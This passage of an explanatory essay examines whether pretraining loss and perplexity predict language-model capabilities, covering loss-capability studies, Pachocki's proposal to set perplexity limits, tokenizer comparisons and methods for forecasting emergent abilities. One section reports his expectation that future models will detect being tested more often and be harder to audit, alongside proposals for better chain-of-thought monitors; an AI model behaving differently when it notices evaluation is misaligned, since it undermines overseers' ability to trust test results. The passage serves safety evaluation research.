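Critics of emergent abilities had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the two exam benchmarks by the probability of the correct option, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. A model that gives each of four options 25 per cent has a Brier score of $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$, and lower is better. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold, but were still no better than 0.75 at the threshold. The test format does not seem to fully explain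 the delay on MMLU either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues think the delay occurs because the exam benchmarks are harder.

They use this result to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss:

$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

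Here $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the threshold, and $f(L)$ rises as the loss falls. An evaluator who tests a checkpoint with a loss of 2.4 will see no improvement on these four benchmarks and cannot predict the later gains by extrapolating from earlier scores. But an evaluator who already knows the threshold from another model can see how close the checkpoint is to it. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used.

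### The training text has to stay the same

Du and colleagues trained all of their own models on the same text, with the same tokenizer and basic design. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which of these conditions matters. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from public models and others from models of about 400 million weights that they trained themselves. Some of the models were transformers, the usual design, and others were Mamba models, which process text through a running internal state instead of attention.

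For each checkpoint, they compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two were related by a shifted power law:

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

$E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{task}}$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that text could reach on each kind of material, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, while changing the tokenizer or the model's design moved it a little. The model's size, the length of the passages and the learning rate hardly affected it.

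The table shows three transformers with 417 million weights, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is general web text, and the Pile is a mixture of sources. All the figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Training text | FineWeb-Edu text | Average of five texts | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
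| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on ordinary text, but the FineWeb-Edu model is far better at predicting the answers to exam questions. The Pile model has the lowest average loss, partly because the Pile is one of the five texts in the average. Ranking the models by average loss would therefore wrongly put it ahead of the FineWeb-Edu model, which does much better on the tasks.

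Even when models are trained on the same text, equal loss on that text only approximately matches equal loss on tasks. A Mamba model and a transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that text, but the Mamba model's average task loss was 3.88 and the transformer's was 4.04. The study also measured only the loss on correct answers, which can follow a smooth curve while a model gets the questions wrong. For one set of Mamba models, this loss followed a smooth curve on the school science questions of ARC Challenge, but accuracy never rose above chance.

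In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data is held fixed, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. They checked it on two transformer designs with 4 to 134 million weights, using tests easy enough for such small models. Accuracy followed the same trend for both designs. They warn that changing the data breaks the correspondence.

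Someone choosing between two designs can pick the one that reaches a given loss with less computation, without knowing which abilities that loss will bring. But loss can be used to predict what a checkpoint can do only if other models trained on the same data have already shown which abilities to expect at that loss.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of how to train on only 200 million tokens, provides a cleaner check. The researchers chose their training methods entirely by loss and ran three benchmarks of science and common sense only afterward, so the benchmark results could not have influenced the choice. Those results followed similar trends to the loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several strategies for expanding a limited supply of training text. Across all the strategies and model sizes, task results fell on a single curve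 when plotted against loss on held-out text, so some changes to the data evidently do little to weaken the link between loss and task performance.

Switching to a very different data mixture partway through a run, as the K2 Team did, would make a curve fitted to the earlier checkpoints an unsafe guide to the later ones. The correspondence between loss and capability depends more on the mixture than on any other condition.

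### Equal loss does not mean equal potential

Du and colleagues limit their claim to models that answer directly from a prompt. They note that earlier researchers had found that models with equal pretraining loss could perform differently after fine-tuning. This restriction is serious because most people use a model only after further training.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tests plasticity, which is how well a model adapts to later training. It compares models of the same design, size and amount of training that differ only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better on later tasks. But some models with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups a model with a lower loss did worse than one with a higher loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that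 weight decay made no difference to their curves, but they tested base models without fine-tuning, so the two results are compatible.

In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), clear differences in perplexity between models almost disappeared after fine-tuning, and the models' ranking changed. Those models had only 16 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

The less accurate of two models can also have the lower loss, because loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 and is right 80 per cent of the time. The second always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 75 per cent of the time. The second model has the lower average log loss.

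$$\text{first model: } -0.8\ln 0.95 - 0.2\ln 0.05 = 0.64$$

$$\text{second model: } -0.75\ln 0.7 - 0.25\ln 0.3 = 0.57$$

The second model has the lower loss, even though it gets more questions wrong, because the first is far too confident in its mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) states the general rule that a more confident model needs a matching rise in accuracy to score better on perplexity. The second model may be better for an evaluator who cares about honest uncertainty, but the ranking is wrong for one who wants to know how many problems the system can solve.

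### Pachocki's case for a shared measure

Jakub Pachocki makes a much larger claim for loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He describes training a language model as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits by giving shorter codes to likelier tokens. In his view, pretraining creates most of a model's new abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring them out.

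OpenAI has long used perplexity on held-out data as its main measure of progress in pretraining. The figures in the essay come from a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, as the Hindustan Times describes it. Pachocki chose that test because it is the one OpenAI now relies on most. He associates each level of loss with something that models at that level could do:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability |
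|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so it is $e^{0.91} = 2.48$ for GPT-4 and $e^{0.76} = 2.14$ for the model that began to solve open problems. The loss is an average per token, so lowering it by 0.15 makes a typical passage of 100 tokens $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times more probable under the model. This is why a difference in the second decimal place can matter in long pieces of work.

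Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. He also expects such models to be harder to audit and to detect more often that they are being tested. He wants developers to agree in advance on how to evaluate them and on limits not to cross until monitoring improves. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The news site PYMNTS notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

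Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers, which is one reason to limit loss instead of computing power. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce a great many such improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. A cap on computing power would not account for them, but any that made models predict better would lower the loss. A member of the evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, made much the same point in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on.

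### Comparing figures from different laboratories

Pachocki lists four objections himself. One is that laboratories use different training data and different test sets, and commentators add that they also use different tokenizers. The tokenizer problem at least has a known solution in bits per byte, which Heineman and colleagues used to score benchmark answers. For a whole passage, it divides the total loss by the length in bytes instead of the number of tokens:

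$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss} \times \text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Suppose Model A's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens, and the model has a loss of 0.90. Model B's tokenizer cuts the same passage into 200 tokens, and the model has a loss of 1.05.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.90 | 225 | 0.325 |
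| Model B | 200 | 1.05 | 210 | 0.303 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but Model B predicts the passage better. Each of Model B's tokens covers more text and is therefore harder to predict, but Model B has fewer tokens to predict.

This may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the test code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to $0.91/0.9$, or about 1.01, on the new scale. Without a correction, the curve would understate the progress since GPT-4, and two models that appear level might not be.

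The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. A small set of code from one company could exaggerate or hide a change, for example if newer training data contained more code in a similar style. Repeating the measurement on several larger texts, in bits per byte, would show whether the curve keeps its shape.

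With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code and obtained a loss of 0.819, or a perplexity of 2.27. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, says that this is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and that the figures are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. The result is an interim assessment because it describes a system between two stages of training. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and that post-training was still under way in mid-October.

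The shared test removes the differences in tokenizer and test text but not the difference in training data. The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that two models that predict OpenAI's code equally well could differ a good deal at law or medicine. The code may also be slightly easier for OpenAI's models to predict if they trained on other work by the same programmers. Suleyman acknowledges that access to OpenAI's test set is a special case, and says future comparisons will need other test sets and perhaps bits per byte. Pachocki responds to the whole objection by saying that developers can find transferable measures if they first commit to openness. This is a reasonable plan, but it does not make today's figures comparable.

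Mowshowitz would accept figures that are not yet comparable between laboratories, because he is mainly interested in how loss changes within one family of models. Such figures could reveal an acceleration but could not support a common limit, because a figure of 0.70 would mean something different in each laboratory.

### What loss leaves out

Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki concedes this but says it is worth tracking because lower perplexity brings new abilities. He also concedes that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, a point that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI laboratories, stressed in response to the graph. The table of abilities above therefore records what happened, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast. But setting a limit does not require a precise forecast. If earlier falls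 in loss brought abilities that surprised developers, that is a reason for caution before the next fall, even if nobody can say which ability it will bring.

A more damaging objection is that loss doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. A base model has to predict each token of a fixed text without working through the problem first. Training it to reason at length before answering can greatly increase what it can do without lowering this loss. This is how GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could have the similar losses that Mowshowitz noted, even though OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes the later model as able to build spreadsheets, use tools and handle complex projects with many steps.

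The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which rates models on a common scale, also shows that much changed in those years. OpenAI's reasoning models rose from 136.6 points with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, while models without extended reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. An uncorrected tokenizer change may hide some progress in pretraining, but it seems unlikely to account for a difference this large.

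Pachocki accepts that reasoning drastically increases capability in a way that perplexity does not measure. He therefore separates the creation of latent abilities from their elicitation, and uses loss only for the first. On this account, GPT-4's low loss made later reasoning models possible. That may well be right, but it weakens loss as a safety limit, because a developer could stop at the agreed loss and still make the system much more capable through post-training. He proposes using "perplexity and other measurements", and the other measurements would have to cover those later gains.

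The last of his objections is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. The meaning of each further improvement depends on where that floor is. Consider two invented values:

| Fall in loss | Share of the avoidable loss removed if the floor is 0.30 | Share removed if the floor is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 25% | 48% |
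| 0.76 to 0.69 | 15% | 44% |

Moving from 0.76 to 0.69 is a modest improvement if the floor is 0.30, but if the floor is 0.60, it is nearly as large in proportion as the whole step from GPT-4 to the model that solved open problems. Pachocki replies that progress in perplexity will appear to slow near the floor, while smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it. It also makes a flattening curve hard to interpret, because a real slowdown and an approach to the floor would look the same.

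### Different models and different moments

OpenAI's figures compare separate base models, so they do not necessarily support conclusions about the moments within one run that an interim assessment compares. If a new model reaches a loss of 0.91 a third of the way through pretraining, it cannot necessarily do what GPT-4 could do. It may have a different design and different training data, it is probably still at a high learning rate, and it has had no post-training.

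The abilities in Pachocki's table may also have causes other than lower loss. Between GPT-4 and the model that reached 0.76, OpenAI changed its post-training as well as its base models. Mowshowitz makes this point about the mathematical results. Loss and mathematical ability clearly improved together, but so did almost everything else about these systems, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other.

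Du and colleagues provide the best reason to think that prediction loss can stand in for general capability, since their checkpoints matched models of other sizes at equal loss. But both they and Lourie and colleagues insist on fixed training data, and that condition very probably does not hold across several years of OpenAI's models. There is a hint of this in Pachocki's own footnotes, where he says that the ability to predict code is a poor guide to the general capability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

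A developer with the checkpoints could test directly whether models with equal loss are equally capable. It would take checkpoints from a new run at the losses where its older base models finished, anneal a copy of each, and give the copies and the older models the same post-training. It would then compare them on the same tasks, including some outside the domain of the text used to measure loss. If the pairs performed alike, loss measured mid-run would be good evidence of how capable the model could become with known methods. If the new checkpoints did better or worse, the developer would at least learn how large an error to allow for.

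The comparison should also include checkpoints from just before and just after each change in the training data, where the correspondence is most likely to fail. For new abilities, the developer would need to write down the loss at which it expects the model to manage each task before the run reaches that loss. Pachocki's list was compiled after the results were known. A record of advance predictions, including the wrong ones, would show whether developers can use loss to anticipate an ability before it appears.

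## Can the finished model be forecast from a partial run?

To forecast what a finished model will be able to do, forecasters usually predict its loss and then convert that loss into a score on a task. The loss forecast tends to be accurate as long as training continues as before, but most forecasting errors come from the conversion into a score.

### From a scaling law to a test score

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers fit it to the results of earlier runs. The most widely used version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

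$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the model being too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

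Suppose $E = 1.7$, $A = B = 400$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, which are close to the values Hoffmann's group estimated. For a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives $1.70 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 2.02$. With only a fifth of the text, the last term is 0.23 and the loss is 2.11, so the remaining four fifths lower the loss by less than 0.1. More text alone could never bring this model's loss below 1.88, because the term for its size stays at 0.18. The formula describes finished models, so a real checkpoint a fifth of the way through a run would usually have a somewhat higher loss until the developer annealed it.

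Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model only by using less text. At the best balance between the two, the avoidable loss $L - E$ is proportional to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $C$ is the number of operations. With the exponents above, that power is −0.15, so ten times as much computation removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable loss.

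To turn the predicted loss into a score, forecasters often use an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is the most the score can rise above $b$, $L_0$ is the loss at which the score has made half of that rise, and $k$ is the steepness. Suppose a test has four options per question, so that $b = 0.25$, and let $a = 0.6$, $L_0 = 2.0$ and $k = 15$. A loss of 2.11 then gives a score of about 35 per cent, and a loss of 2.02 gives about 50 per cent. On this part of the curve, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss moves the predicted score by about four points.

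The forecaster has to estimate $a$, $k$ and $L_0$ from models already tested. If all of those models scored at chance, their results determine $b$ and almost nothing else. Many curves fit those results equally well, including some that stay flat and some that are about to rise sharply.

### Extending one run or a ladder of smaller ones

A developer partway through a training run can forecast the finished model by extrapolating from the run's checkpoints so far. The developer can instead train a ladder, a series of smaller models made by the same recipe and trained to completion, and extrapolate from them to the large model.

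A ladder of smaller models gives a forecast before the large run starts, and interim tests can then show whether the run is on course. The ladder's models are all fully trained, so the forecaster is using finished models to predict a finished model. But the trend must be extrapolated a long way, often over a factor of hundreds or thousands in computation. Extrapolating from a partial run covers a much shorter distance. After a fifth of the training text, only a factor of five remains, and the model is the same one throughout. But later training may differ from earlier training, as it did for K2-Horizon.

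The best-known ladder forecasts are in OpenAI's GPT-4 report from 2023. Before training had finished, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its pass rate on part of a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. Both predictions came close. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the pass-rate forecast concerned an ability that had already appeared in smaller models, so OpenAI had a trend to extend.

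Building a good ladder takes more work than the formula suggests, because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. A carelessly tuned small model makes the trend look steeper or shallower than it is. Lourie and colleagues studied models with 4 to 268 million weights, fitting the law to the smaller ones and testing it on the largest. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Such a search is practical because the models are tiny: one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

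Even their well-tuned laws were reliable only over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, independent fits to different samples of runs diverged, mainly because their estimates of $E$ varied. In an invented example, one fit has an $E$ of 1.7 and another has an $E$ of 1.5, and both give a loss of 3.20 for the smallest model and 2.76 for a model with ten times the computation. At a hundred times the computation, they still agree to within 0.02. At ten thousand times, they predict 2.08 and 2.02, which corresponds to a difference of more than ten points on the S-shaped curve above.

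### How often task scores follow a smooth curve

GPT-4's coding score covered a single task that OpenAI had chosen. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how typical such regularity is by re-examining the 46 tasks in an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that language models scale reliably. They sorted the tasks by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores on only 18 of the 46 (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

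The trend also depended on seemingly harmless choices, such as which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different text, a researcher has to measure their loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues used C4, a collection of web text, models trained on C4 and on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they used a collection of computer code instead, the C4 models appeared far better at equal loss. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the same switch reversed which training text looked better.

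They then compared the trends on ten tasks that Gadre's group shared with another study. Three differed between the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study and improved cleanly in the other. The studies had used different numbers of answer options, among other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

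The 39 per cent figure is the share of tasks in one collection that scaled smoothly, not the chance that any given forecast will succeed. Much larger models might show a clear trend on tasks where these models were mostly guessing. But a developer who has never seen a task scale smoothly in its own set-up has little reason to assume that it will. Forecasting an average over many tasks is safer, although the average gives little information about any one dangerous skill.

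### Learning from other training runs

If no single formula suits every task, a forecaster can train a program on past runs to learn the shapes of their accuracy curves. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* with a small neural network of 19.5 million weights. They trained it on the public records of 144 language-model runs, which covered six model sizes, from 90 million to a billion weights, and 24 text datasets. Each run had results for 66 tasks, giving 9,504 curves of accuracy over time.

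The network predicts a range of likely scores at a chosen later point. Its inputs are the accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the computation between checkpoints, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gave to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. Hu and colleagues expected the full list of probabilities to contain useful information that an average loss leaves out.

The researchers gave the network the first 20 per cent of each run it had not trained on and had it forecast the scores over the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the S-shaped curve, even though they supplied the curve with the true later losses instead of making it predict them. The test runs included Pythia, a family of older open models with up to 12 billion weights, and a 7-billion-weight model that is not a pure transformer. On these less familiar models, the S-shaped curve's error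 was about four times as large as on repeats of the training runs.

About 90 per cent of the improvement came from learning the shapes of past accuracy curves, and only 10 per cent from the token probabilities. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, as its 80 per cent ranges contained the true score 77.6 per cent of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish ahead on a task 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the S-shaped curve and 50 per cent for random guessing.

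Whether an average error of two points is good depends on how much the scores varied. On MMLU, the network was off by 2.0 points, but always guessing the average MMLU score of the training runs would have given an error of only 3.9, because most of these small models scored close to chance. The network did better on HellaSwag, where its error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for guessing the average. The overall error of 1.99 points is an average over all later checkpoints, so it includes many short forecasts, and even the longest covers only a factor of five in computation. All 66 tasks were multiple choice, so it is unknown whether the method would work for writing programs or long projects.

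### Reading over an expert's shoulder

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) replaces general loss with measurements related to the task. The researchers give the model a worked solution by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each token. One measurement is whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely predictions, and another is how far down the model's ranking it came. They combine ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as counting rare words more heavily, to get 80 possible proxies for each task.

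A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the steps in a correct solution. A proxy based on those probabilities can therefore rise while the model's benchmark score is still zero. Measuring it takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

Patel and colleagues tested this on the pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they chose a proxy using only early checkpoints and fitted a curve predicting accuracy from the proxy on checkpoints up to step 80,000. They then applied the curve to the final checkpoint at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. They also fitted similar curves to predict accuracy from loss on web text and from the number of steps. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

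| Benchmark | Proxy | Loss | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy had the smallest average error but was best on only five of the ten benchmarks. Each figure is the error at one checkpoint of one run, so a poor curve may have an error of 0.0 or 0.1 because it happened to pass through the right point. The averages are more trustworthy than any row above them, though ten benchmarks on a single model are limited evidence.

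A forecaster at step 80,000 would also have to predict the proxy's future value. Patel and colleagues tested this separately, over a shorter distance, on six harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics and GPQA. They fitted the proxies up to step 350,000 and extrapolated to about four times that step, with an average error of 3 per cent of the proxies' range over training. They did not show that they could then forecast accuracy on those benchmarks. The best proxy also varied from task to task, so anyone using the method on a new task would have to choose one from early checkpoints and hope that it keeps working.

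### Can an ability appear without warning?

All of these methods extend a trend, so they cannot forecast an ability that stays absent for most of the run and then appears quickly, which is the outcome that would worry an evaluator most. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to this possibility in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and argued that nobody could have predicted the larger models' scores from the smaller ones'.

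In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
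|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily from one row to the next, but an evaluator who looks only at whole answers sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. With a true success rate of 0.1 per cent, the model has an 82 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 problems.

One way to avoid sudden jumps in a score is to measure something that changes gradually, such as accuracy per token or the probability of the correct answer. Another is to take the logarithm of the score. If a model gets each token right with independent probability $p$, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability $p^{10}$. The logarithm of $p^{10}$ is ten times the logarithm of $p$, so a score that jumps on the ordinary scale rises steadily on the logarithmic one. OpenAI used this approach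 in its coding forecast for GPT-4, extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself.

The argument shows that scores can jump without a jump in the model, but the jump in scores can still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an attack on a computer network either gets in or doesn't. If all-or-nothing success is what matters, the evaluator needs to know when the model will achieve it, and a smooth measurement helps only if there is a known way to convert it into a forecast of that success. The conversion is easy in the toy example because the tokens are independent and there are exactly ten, but in a long project errors cluster, some mistakes are recoverable, and nobody knows the right exponent.

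Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. Snell and colleagues scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability of the correct answer and still found that performance stayed flat before improving. Du and colleagues had found the same on their exam benchmarks.

### The part that luck plays

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size. But two runs with the same recipe differ in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to see how much the seed matters. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

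At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that had learned such a method rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could get either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

Suppose a researcher trains one model at each of four increasing sizes, and the chances of success are 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. There is a 54 per cent chance that one or more of the smallest models fail and all the larger ones succeed. The results would then suggest a threshold between two neighbouring sizes, which could be any neighbouring pair, even though the underlying chance rises in equal steps. In another 39 per cent of cases, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

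The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measurement, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so Schaeffer's argument doesn't explain them. Wei's idea of a fixed threshold doesn't fit the results well either. No model below a minimum size succeeded (about three layers in the addition task), but the typical model began to succeed only at a larger size. One failed run at a given size didn't prove that models of that size couldn't learn the task.

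Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in real language models. Training one from scratch 80 times would have taken too much computation, so they took Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 copies scored near zero because they did not give answers in the required format. With 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all the copies scored around chance or better. When a version of the model with three times as many weights was trained on the 10 per cent mixture, no group failed.

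The experiment mostly measured whether the models relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, and resetting two layers only roughly imitates a new training run. Nobody has trained a frontier model dozens of times to see whether important abilities emerge in some runs but not others. If they do, a good forecast would have to be a probability, such as "a 70 per cent chance of this ability by the end of the run", and a ladder with one model per rung could easily mislead. Developers who repeat a run with a new seed would also need to test the new model separately.

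### Fine-tuning a weaker model on the task

If a model scores at chance on a task, an evaluator can try to find out how close it is to succeeding by fine-tuning it on examples of the task. Snell and colleagues did this and found that fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, and therefore earlier in training, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. The improvement began even earlier when they fine-tuned on more examples.

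They describe each curve with two straight pieces:

$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max(E_D - L,\, 0)$$

$B$ is the score before any improvement, $A$ is the slope afterwards, and $E_D$ is the loss at which improvement begins after fine-tuning on $D$ examples. (These letters have nothing to do with those in the scaling law.) The starting point then follows its own law:

$$E_D = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

The forecaster fits the constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Setting $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

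Suppose improvement begins at a loss of 2.20 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples and at 2.10 after 1,000. If $\alpha$ is 1, each halving of the data lowers this threshold by about 0.033. Going from 1,000 examples to 5 takes between seven and eight halvings, so the forecaster can predict that improvement with a five-example prompt will begin at a loss of about 1.85, without having tested any model at that loss.

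The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They forecast from pretraining checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight model, all of which scored at or very near chance when prompted, and checked the forecasts against the models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four benchmarks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss.

The later checkpoints were then removed to find out how early the forecast would still have worked. How far ahead the forecast reached is measured as the computation used for the first model that showed the ability, divided by the computation used for the best model included in the forecast.

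| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the computation |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Within a single run, computation grows in proportion to the amount of text processed, so a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through has used a quarter of the final computation. An evaluator with that checkpoint might therefore be able to predict an ability that the model will gain by the end. This assumes that the result, which came from models of different sizes, also applies to one continuing run, which should be roughly true if models with equal loss behave alike.

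The tolerance of 0.1 is generous, however. In the worked example of the scaling law, training on the last four fifths of the text lowered the loss by less than 0.1, so a forecast could count as successful even if it predicted that an ability would appear a fifth of the way through the run and it appeared at the end. Many of the actual errors were smaller than 0.1, though. The method also predicts only when improvement begins, not how good the model will become.

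Snell and colleagues could not check one of their forecasts. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16 per cent of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. They estimated that a model trained by the same recipe would start to improve at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released such a model. The result shows that fine-tuning makes improvement start earlier on harder tasks too, but it does not confirm the predicted size.

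It is unclear why fine-tuning does this. It may bring out an ability that the model already has in a weak form, or it may speed up a change that pretraining would have made later. The method works as a forecast in either case, but the difference matters to an evaluator worried about misuse, because if the ability is already there, someone who obtained the checkpoint could bring it out by fine-tuning and use it today.

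### Giving part of the answer away

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test easier, instead of changing the model by fine-tuning, until even weak models get something right. They give the model three kinds of hint. Truncation shows it the first part of a worked solution, and masking shows it the whole solution with some words hidden. In logit mixing, a stronger model that has the solution helps choose each token of the answer.

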